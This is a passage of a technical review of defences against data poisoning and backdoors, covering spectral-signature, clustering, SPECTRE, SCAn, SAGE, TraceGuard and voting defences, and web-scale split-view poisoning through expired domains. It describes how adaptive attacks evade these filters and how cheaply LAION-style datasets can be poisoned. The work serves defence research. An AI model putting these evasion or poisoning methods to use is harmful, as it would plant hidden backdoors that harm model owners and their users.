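### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two groups. Write R(x) for the representation of an image x, taken from one of the network's later layers. After training on the untrusted data, the defender does the following for each class:

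- Compute the average representation R̄ of the class and subtract it from every R(xᵢ).
- Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, the direction in which the class varies most.
- Score every image by its squared projection on that direction, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
- Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisoned images the defender assumes there could be.

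The defender then retrains from scratch on what is left.

This filter detects poisoned points because they create the main direction in the data, whereas creating a main direction could let them escape the singular-value filter that Koh and colleagues defeated.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of 5,000. Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of classes and marked images of one class to pass as the other. With 250 marked images, the attack success rate was about 90% or higher for most marks, though it was as low as 74% for one. The paper highlights eight runs with this number of marked images. The filter removed every marked image in four of them and left between 7 and 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate in all eight was within one percentage point of a clean model's, so even 57 remaining images were too few to plant the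 backdoor.

The procedure also removes many clean images. If it assumes 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At most 250 of those 3,750 images are poisoned, so it deletes at least 3,500 clean ones, or 7% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 this did not visibly reduce accuracy on clean test images, which stayed between 92% and 93%.

Tran and colleagues also recorded how the poison changed a class's singular values, which measure how much the class varies in each of its main directions. In one case, adding planes labelled as birds to the genuine birds raised the top three values from 1,194, 1,116 and 968 to 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, as one would expect if the planes had added a new direction of variation larger than the natural ones.

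### How far apart the two groups must be

The same paper proves a condition under which the filter works. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, the average clean and average poisoned representations differ by a vector Δ, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The covariance of the whole class is then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is extra variance created by the gap, and all of it lies along the line between the two averages. The other two terms together contribute at most σ² in any direction. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, it must have at least as much variance as the direction of Δ, which gives

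(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ² / (ε(1 − ε))

If ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε and ε is below one half, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so v points mostly along the gap. Projected on v, the two averages are at least 2σ/√ε apart, and by Chebyshev's inequality at most a fraction ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own average. A threshold between the groups therefore misses at most about a fraction ε of the poisoned images and wrongly flags at most about the same fraction of the clean ones.

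The required gap is σ√(6/ε), which is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ when 1% is. Rarer poison is harder to detect because the extra variance shrinks with ε while the natural variance stays the same. This is also a good reason to check one class at a time, since poison concentrated in one class is a larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes these two shares, which differ by a factor of about ten for CIFAR-10. The 250 planted images are 5% of the target class but only 0.5% of the dataset, which would require a gap of about 35σ.

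The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the planes and birds probably didn't meet it. Adding the planes moved the average of the class by 6.2. If there were 500 planes, which fits the recorded singular values, the gap between the average plane and the average bird was about 68. That is four times the largest natural standard deviation, and the lemma requires eight. The filter works at smaller gaps because Chebyshev's inequality also covers distributions much stranger than those of real images. But with only 125 planes at the same distance, a rough calculation puts the singular value along the gap at about 1,000, below the 1,194 that the birds have on their own, so v would point along some ordinary difference between birds.

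Activation clustering has a similar limit. k-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances to the cluster centres. Separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones reduces the squared distance by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² per example, where ε is the poisoned fraction and Δ is the difference between the two groups' means. Splitting a bell-shaped cloud through the middle reduces it by about 0.64σ², where σ² is the cloud's variance along the direction of the split. When the poison is rare enough, the second reduction is larger, so k-means splits the clean images in half instead of separating out the poison.

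### SPECTRE and SCAn

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that small amounts of poison did defeat both filters. They labelled marked trucks as deer in CIFAR-10, applied each filter, retrained, and measured the attack success rate:

| Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
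| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters deleted genuine deer images and left the marked truck images, which raised the poisoned share of the class.

The middle row is hard to reconcile with the original tests of spectral signatures, in which the method usually removed most of 250 planted images. Hayase and colleagues built their network to match the earlier one, so the difference probably comes from the particular classes and mark. Their version of clustering also differed slightly from the original. It was given the right group to delete from, but it removed a fixed number of that group's images at random.

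The older methods fail when the poison differs from clean images in a direction where clean images vary little. Suppose the clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 2.5% of the class is poison lying 8 units away in the second. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 2.6, but the top singular vector still follows the first, where the variance is 100. The defender can correct for this by first whitening the data, which means dividing the values in each direction by the clean standard deviation. The clean images then have a variance of 1 in both directions, and the poisoned direction stands out at about 2.6.

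Whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, but the defender has only a mix of clean and poisoned images. SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, whose estimate provably stays close to the true covariance when a small share of the points is arbitrary, provided the clean points follow a bell curve and there are enough of them. The number needed grows with the square of the number of dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images with 4,096 dimensions each. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto its leading k directions, choosing the k that gives the highest average anomaly score. It also uses this average to identify the target class, and did so correctly in every test where the attack success rate was above 33%.

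The robust estimate accounts for much of the improvement. In one test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 37 of them when it whitened with the ordinary covariance and 123 with the robust one.

The anomaly score is also different. If h is a whitened representation and C is the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

hᵀQh / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1))

With α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of h and counts every direction equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 as a compromise, meant for attackers who divide the poison into groups with different marks, which spreads its trace over several directions. When 250 poisoned images carried two different marks, filtering by squared length missed 69 of them, filtering by the top direction missed 97, and filtering with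 α = 4 missed 30. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests of clean-label poisoning, including some in which spectral signatures found none.

Tang and colleagues had earlier proposed a different source for the natural variation, namely the other classes. Their method, SCAn, treats each representation as a sum

r = μ + e

where μ is the identity shared by the whole class, such as one person's face, and e is variation such as lighting, pose or expression. It assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution from a small clean set and then asks of each class whether one identity explains it or whether two do much better. To find the best pair, μ₁ and μ₂, SCAn splits the class along the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where S is the covariance of e. It adjusts the split and the two identities in turn until they settle, and a likelihood-ratio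 test then compares the two explanations. Multiplying by S⁻¹ plays much the same part as whitening in SPECTRE, since it plays down directions in which images vary naturally.

The assumption of shared variation suits faces and traffic signs, where every class appears under the same range of lighting and angles. It is less plausible when one class varies far more than the rest. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to detect a backdoor that works only on images from one class and whose marked images blend into the target class. This backdoor was an early case of attackers adapting to these filters.

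An outside test found limits to both SPECTRE and SCAn. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) presents DOORPING, an attack that plants a backdoor in the few synthetic images that dataset distillation produces from a large training set, and tests both methods against it. SPECTRE separated the poisoned data well in a set of house-number photographs but not in CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%, even though the testers had restricted it to the target class. SCAn failed to identify that class.

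### What the filters need

All four methods start from a network that has already learned the backdoor, so the defender needs at least one extra training run and access to the network's internal layers. If the network hasn't learned the backdoor, as with the digits that Clarke and colleagues poisoned before they added clean ones, there may be no trace to find.

Filters that look for clusters need class labels, since they compare each image with others that have the same label. Training text for language models rarely has such labels, so the filters are harder to use on it.

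Spectral signatures and SPECTRE require a guess at the amount of poison. If a class has 500 poisoned images and the defender assumes 250, the filter deletes 375 images, 1.5 times the guess, and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. In the truck and deer experiment, 125 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of 63%. If the guess is too high, the filter deletes clean images, and if the dataset has no poison, every image it deletes is clean. Activation clustering doesn't need a guess if the defender judges the groups by retraining, but this takes even more training runs.

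Finally, clean images must be the majority in the target class, because a filter that flags the smaller group will delete them if the poisoned images outnumber them. An attacker can more easily outnumber the clean images by putting all the poison into one small class.

### Speech commands

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, tested an attack that left the target class without a clean majority. They used about 85,500 one-second recordings in twelve classes. Ten classes were single commands such as "left" and "stop", and one large class held assorted other words. The attack added a quiet sound to 10% of the recordings in the large class and labelled them "left". After training, the model classified 99.75% of test recordings from the large class as "left" when the sound was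 added.

Neither of the 2018 filters stopped the attack, which still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the clean ones, while spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that these older filters are better suited to data with a smaller share of poison. The counts support this, since 60% of the recordings labeled "left" were poisoned (about 5,400, against 3,577 genuine ones).

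Their own filter first trains a network called DINO on the poisoned recordings without using their labels. One copy of the network learns to match another copy's output when the two receive the same recording with different noise and echo added, so the representations reflect mainly how a recording sounds. k-means then sorts the representations into 1,000 clusters, and the filter deletes every recording whose label differs from the most common label in its cluster. A planted recording of another word tends to fall in a cluster of similar recordings, where the label "left" is uncommon. Projecting the representations to spread the remaining classes apart, then clustering again, makes the filter more precise.

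The method removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean recordings, and cut the attack success rate from 99.75% to 0.25%. It can work on a class that is mostly poison because it needs a clean majority only within each small cluster.

When Thebaud and colleagues made the added sound five times louder, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poison and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The sound had probably become the most noticeable feature of the poisoned recordings, so they clustered together and their shared false label became the majority label in their cluster. The filter also relies on poisoned recordings having wrong labels, so it does little against clean-label poisoning. Even a few dozen poisoned recordings left in the data sharply raised the attack's success rate.

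Deleting suspect images only from the class that had the most of them reduced the loss of clean data to 0.26%, but the attack then succeeded 5% of the time. In a variant where the poison came from a smaller class, this method deleted images from the wrong class, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

### Training shared across devices

In federated learning, the server never sees the training examples, so it can't run these filters on them. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes a way to use SPECTRE to separate malicious participants from honest ones and train a second model only on the honest participants' data.

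*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) moves the filtering to the devices. Each device runs both spectral signatures and activation clustering on its own data and collects every image that either method flags. It then trains a small generator, a network that produces new images resembling the flagged ones, and sends it to the server along with its usual update. The server averages the generators. When training ends, the server uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 suspicious-looking images. It then trains the shared model to give every class equal probability on those images while still classifying 500 clean images correctly. This repairs the model after training and deletes nothing from the training data.

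The experiments simulated 100 devices, of which 20% to 40% were malicious and had poisoned 30% of their own data. Averaged over three types of attack, the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 4.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 3.9% on German traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 81.7% to 77.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.2% to 91.2% on the traffic signs. Using both filters gave a lower attack success rate than either one alone in most conditions, though a single filter was enough to keep it below 10%.

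The flagged images must include many clean ones, because each device treats the smaller k-means group in every class as suspicious, whether or not the class contains poison. On a malicious device, the smaller group in the target class may be the genuine one, since the poisoned 30% of the device's data can easily outnumber the real members of a single class. The 500 clean images came from the test set, which slightly inflates the accuracy figures.

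A more serious weakness is that Wehbi and colleagues assume malicious devices will poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including the filtering. Someone who controls a device could train its generator on harmless images, and the server would have no flagged examples to compare it with.

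## Backdoored images that do not form a separate cluster

Cluster filters work only if marked images form a cluster separate from the genuine images of the target class. Some attackers who controlled training had already removed this separation by penalising the network for keeping the two groups apart. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced two attacks designed to do the same when the attacker supplies only a few images and the victim trains the network. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE all largely missed these attacks.

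### When the trigger does not settle the label

In the classic backdoor attack, the mark alone predicts the label, and the network's strong response to it sets the marked images apart. Qi and colleagues made the mark a poor predictor by putting it on images from every class and giving only some of them the target label. Half of the marked images kept their true labels in the first attack (Adaptive-Blend) and two thirds in the second (Adaptive-Patch). If the marked images come evenly from ten classes, a network that put all of them in the target class would be wrong about 45% of the time in the first attack and 60% in the second. To fit them all, it has to combine the mark with other details of each picture, so the mark's signal can be only strong enough to change the label in combination with those details. The attacks therefore shrink Δ, the gap between the poisoned and clean averages in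 Tran and colleagues' condition, and the extra variance used to detect spectral signatures shrinks with the square of Δ.

A weak link between mark and label normally weakens the backdoor. The attacker compensates by using a fainter or partial mark in the training images and the full mark on test inputs, so the evidence for the target class is stronger at test time than in any marked training image that kept its true label. The mark also varies between training images, which scatters their representations.

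Qi and colleagues compared the two adaptive attacks with six standard attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the target label, about 3% of the target class, and the adaptive attacks also added 150 or 300 marked images with true labels. Without a filter, the adaptive attacks succeeded 76.5% and 97.5% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. The table gives the detection rate for only the 150 images with the target label and the attack success rate after retraining.

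| Filter | Detection rate, six standard attacks | Detection rate, Adaptive-Blend | Detection rate, Adaptive-Patch | Success after filtering, Blend / Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% / 94.8% |

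SPECTRE's results are the clearest evidence that the disguise works, because SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison from every standard attack. The other filters already missed poison in some of those attacks. Activation clustering, for instance, removed nothing from two of the six.

The silhouette score was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the standard attacks and about 0.11 and 0.09 for the adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues had found scores of 0.11 or less for clean classes, though with different data and networks.

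### What the disguise costs the attacker

Adding correctly labelled marked images to the training set hides the poison better but weakens the backdoor. With no such images, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 89.0% of the time on an undefended network, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and cut the success rate to 9.1%. With 450, SPECTRE found none of the poison, but the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time even without a filter. The attack worked best against SPECTRE with about 200 such images, succeeding 78% of the time after filtering.

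The attacker can't just add more poison either. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of falsely labelled images towards 1,000, the filters began to work again, even though the number of correctly labelled images rose in proportion. The mark had become common enough for the network to learn a strong signal for it anyway. Using very little poison did not protect an attack that lacked the disguise. When an ordinary attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 84% of them, and the attack's success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7%.

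When Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images labeled as poisoned or clean, it could still partly separate the two groups. The filters have to find the direction that separates them without those labels, and natural variation among the images obscures it. A defender who already had a few confirmed poisoned images would have an advantage.

### Poison with correct labels

A person inspecting Qi and colleagues' poisoned images could still notice the wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that uses correct labels and keeps the trigger out of the training data. It suits a victim who takes a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer. The attacker slightly alters photographs of the target class, say dogs, so that the network represents them similarly to pictures of another class with the trigger added.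 The altered photographs still look like dogs and are labeled "dog". Training on them shifts the last layer's decision boundary, so that real pictures of the other class with the trigger are classified as dogs.

Saha and colleagues tested ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger averaged 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean model, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was 98.2%. They ran the spectral signatures filter on the class known to contain the poison and set it to delete 135 images. It found none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and found 55 and 8 in the other two. Deleting 135 of the 900 images at random would have removed 15 poisoned images on average. So in most pairs, the poisoned images looked more typical than the clean ones along the direction the filter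 used.

This attacker knew which pretrained network the victim would use. In a variant of the attack, retraining three layers instead of one raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 50% to 65%. Correct labels alone are not enough to defeat the filters. One of the six standard attacks Qi and colleagues used was a clean-label attack, and SPECTRE removed all of its poison.

Filters can also fail because they examine a representation that doesn't contain the trigger. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, showed this with spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses over time. These networks often use data from cameras that record each change in brightness as a separate timed event. The attack changes the timing of events in correctly labelled recordings but not the number of events at each pixel, so a picture made by adding up all the events stays the same.

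The best version of the attack succeeded every time in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. But in three of the six, the two stronger versions lowered accuracy on clean recordings by 8 to 26 percentage points, which an owner with a clean model for comparison would notice.

To apply the cluster filters, Riaño and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over time, which discards most of the timing. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean recordings, activation clustering caught none of the poison from the version of the attack that squeezes all events into a short burst. Spectral signatures caught all of it in two of the six combinations but was unreliable in the others. A much simpler check, which compares how events are spread over time with their spread in clean recordings, caught at least 93% of the poison in every test. Its designers knew what the attack did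 to the timing, and they don't claim it would stop an attacker who kept those measurements normal.

### A backdoor or a natural feature

According to Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, better representations may not be enough to separate backdoored images from clean ones. They pasted hats onto some ImageNet cats without changing the labels, and the trained network then tended to classify other things with hats as cats. Some triggers also occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

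Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. They support this with examples rather than a formal theorem, but it follows from a short argument. Suppose a dataset contains many pictures of cats in hats. An attacker could have produced it, but so could an honest collector who happened to find such pictures. If the two datasets are identical, any check that uses only the data must give the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

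This rules out a detector that works on every possible dataset, but a detector could still work on the datasets people actually collect. Honest photographers rarely produce hundreds of pictures with the same small coloured square, all of dogs, so a defender can reasonably suspect such a pattern. The argument also doesn't apply to evidence from outside the file, such as who submitted the pictures and when. And the owner may not need to know whether anyone acted maliciously, because a classifier that a tennis ball can fool has a weakness either way. However, networks need many of their strong features, and a check that deletes them all would also remove, for example, the few pictures of a rare dog breed.

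Khaddaj and colleagues examined the assumptions behind existing defences. Cluster filters rely on poisoned and clean images having separate representations, which Qi and colleagues' attacks avoid. Other defences rely on the trigger being small or having a certain shape, which isn't true of a hat used as a trigger. Still others rely on poisoned examples not helping the network learn to classify clean ones, but a clean-label example can contain genuine features that do help.

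Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with some feature when exactly k other images with that feature are in the training set. A higher output means that the model is more confident in the image's given label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more such image helps. A working backdoor must have a high strength at some k, since the model fails on the trigger when k is zero and responds to it reliably once all the poison is included.

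The defender doesn't know the features in advance, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much each training image affects the model's output on every other one. They trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the output on an image from which other images were in the training set. In these formulas, poisoned images strongly increase the predicted outputs on one another. Finding the exact group with the strongest mutual effect would take too long, so they ran many approximate searches from random starting points, scored each image by how often it appeared in the groups they found, and deleted the 10% with the highest scores.

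In eight experiments, with between 1.5% and 10% of the data poisoned, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85%, from starting values that ranged from 11% to 76%. The networks then classified images almost equally well with and without the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, which assumes that training on poisoned data doesn't improve accuracy on clean images, did at least as well in six of the experiments, but in one of the other two it left accuracy on images with the trigger at 71%.

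The detector requires training 100,000 networks, and it can miss poisoned images when there are many of them. In one experiment with 5% poison, half the poisoned images were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the data instead of 50% solved this. Khaddaj and colleagues could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would have to guess the right subset size.

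A weaker trigger might escape detection if some natural feature is stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better backdoor, so there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's trigger first. That is consistent as a definition, but it doesn't help an owner whose model still responds to the attacker's trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues' eight experiments also didn't include Qi and colleagues' attacks, which weaken the link between the trigger and the label.

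### Starting from a few verified examples

A defender can avoid some of these assumptions by using images known to be clean. Confusion Training, for example, trains a network on the suspicious data together with clean images that have been given random labels. The random labels prevent the network from learning the real connection between images and labels, but it still learns the connection between the trigger and the target label. Suspicious images whose assigned labels the network still predicts are therefore probably poisoned.

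Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, explain that methods relying on trusted images can be fragile. Existing methods need between 100 and 10,000 verified clean images, and earlier research found that five such methods failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 was enough to make it fail. In the same research, 48 professional annotators checked for poisoned images and missed more than 86% of those with correct labels and subtle changes.

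SAGE uses a much smaller set that includes confirmed poison. In the main CIFAR-10 tests it had 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns each image into a representation. The anomaly score of a candidate image i is a weighted average over the verified images j:

score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

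Here sim is the similarity of two representations, g is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE deletes every image that scores at least 0.5. It fits no parameters to the 22 images, so it can't overfit them.

Han and colleagues first tested three clean-label attacks that each aim to change a model's answer for one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It deleted 1.5% to 2% of the dataset, and between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. Without a defence, two of the attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. With SAGE, no attack succeeded in more than one trial out of 20. With Confusion Training, the same attacks succeeded in 5% to 70% of trials.

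SAGE's results on backdoors were weaker. It cut the success rates of four clean-label attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. For three of the four, this was well below the rate left by activation clustering or SPECTRE, but the remaining backdoors would still be useful to an attacker. On a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only half the poisoned images, though removing them was enough to reduce one targeted attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

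Someone also has to find the first two poisoned images. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poison they see, they would need to look at about 1,400 random images to find two. Slower forensic work could reduce that number, but Han and colleagues don't measure how much inspection it would take. They also don't test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the verified clean set, or if an attacker makes the poisoned images unlike one another. They consider dissimilar poisoned images a threat to the method's central premise, because SAGE can find only poison that resembles the confirmed examples.

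### Pictures with captions

In a dataset of captioned pictures, a filter can compare the captions as well as the pictures. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a small set of poisoned picture-caption pairs must push the model in the same direction to have any effect, however normal each pair looks. This can leave patterns across the dataset. For example, if an attacker repeats a phrase in the captions of many different pictures, the captions will be similar even though the pictures are not.

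TraceGuard measures such patterns in six ways, using existing image and text models, so the defender doesn't have to train the victim model first. One measure checks how closely an image's caption matches those of the ten most similar images. Another checks whether deleting a phrase from the caption improves that match. TraceGuard then ranks all the image-caption pairs by these measures and looks for pairs near the top of several rankings. It sets the number to delete according to where the agreement between rankings drops, so the defender doesn't need to estimate how much of the data is poisoned.

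In 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23% of the clean ones. In 13 of the set-ups, the attack's success measure was at most 1% after training on the filtered data. But removing most of the poison didn't always stop the attack. In one case TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, and the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of that attack, the success rate was 79% after deleting only the poison TraceGuard had found and 1.6% after deleting all the poison.

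Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. Giving one attack two alternative phrasings cut the detection rate from 100% to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Changing both the pictures and the text in another attack cut detection to 1%, but also cut its success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. The tradeoff between disguise and strength that Qi and colleagues measured applies here too, but some attackers can still succeed more often by disguising their attacks.

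Li and colleagues found that TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tested below 5%. On unpoisoned data, it still deleted 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixed one. An owner therefore can't conclude that a dataset was poisoned just because TraceGuard deletes a tenth of it.

### Training many models and taking a vote

A defender can also leave the poison in the data and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts, trains one model on each, and makes every prediction by a vote among the k models. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its contents, so adding one example can't move any of the others. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model votes the same way if its data hasn't changed. Each added example can then affect only one model.

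Suppose 1,000 models classify a picture, and 620 vote for "dog" and 380 for "cat". An attacker who takes over one "dog" model and makes it vote "cat" narrows the lead of 240 by two. After 119 such changes, "dog" still wins by 501 to 499. With 120 there is a tie, which a fixed rule decides. Fewer than 120 added examples therefore can't change the answer, whatever they contain. If the attacker alters existing examples instead, each one counts as a deletion plus an addition and can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only 59 of them. In general, if the winning class c has n_c votes, the number of additions and deletions that the vote can tolerate is

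ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

where t_c′ is 1 if class c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like or where the poison lies. Unlike the ceiling that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated for filtered data, it doesn't require a clean copy of the dataset. The owner can count the votes of models trained on suspicious data and conclude that, if the data contains no more than ρ added examples, the clean data would have given the same answer, even for a picture with a trigger. But the guarantee applies to one picture at a time, and a close vote gives almost no guarantee. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that voting methods assume the poison is a small part of the dataset.

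The main cost is accuracy, because each model learns from so little. Levine and Feizi measured how many additions or deletions the vote could tolerate on at least half of the test images while still giving the right answer:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
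| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting works well for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee covers nine added images out of 50,000, far fewer than the 150 that Qi and colleagues planted. The vote is right only 70% of the time, compared with 92% for their ordinary network, which has a different design. With 1,000 models, each trains on about 50 images, and the vote gets more than half the test images wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues trace the problem to features that appear in only a few examples. Real datasets contain many such features, which a model needs to be accurate, but splitting the data leaves most of the models without them.

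Training many small models can take less time than training one large one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model narrower as the number of models grew, and tested this on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures. One large model took 5.3 hours to train on a single graphics processor, while 16 narrow ones took 2.9 hours in total. Answering took about two to eight times as long as with one model, because every model has to process every picture. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models can guarantee an answer against at most eight added examples, so a guarantee against hundreds would need many more models.

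*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by splitting the data into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several models. There may be little room for further improvement of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate and argues that voting already comes within a constant factor of it, if the individual models learn as much as possible from their data.

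If that is right, defenders would gain most from models that need fewer examples. Levine and Feizi showed how much this can help when an attacker can change labels but not pictures. All the models can then safely learn from the whole set of unlabelled pictures, and only the labels have to be split among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, their vote was right 89% of the time, and on half the test images it could tolerate 392 changed labels.

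## Web-scale datasets and checks on where data came from

Most experiments on image backdoors begin with the poisoned examples already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) identified two ways an attacker with little money and no inside access could get them there. The attacker can change a web page after a dataset's maintainers have reviewed it, or get a change into a scheduled copy of a page before moderators review it. Provenance checks can largely block both methods, even if the defender doesn't know what a poisoned example looks like.

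### Datasets distributed as links

Many of the largest image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of including the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so people who train on them download them from the original websites. Whoever controls one of those websites can change what its addresses return after the list is published.

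Website owners rent their domain names and have to keep renewing them. Once a name has lapsed, anyone can register it cheaply and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and a later downloader see different pictures at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions but can pick domains whose captions suit the attack.

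To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M for $60 a year. The table below includes three datasets that appeared after the study's first version. Its last column shows what each dataset offered when Carlini and colleagues revised the study for a 2024 conference.

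| Dataset (release year) | Images, millions | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Integrity information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | hashes, rarely checked |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | hashes, rarely checked |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | none |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | hashes, added after the study |
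| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | hashes, added after the study |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | hashes, added after the study |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | perceptual hashes only |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (2023) | 276 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | none |
| OBELISC (2023) | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | none |
| MMC4-FF (2023) | 375 | 0.14% | at least 0.01% | none |

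Older datasets had a larger share of expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000.

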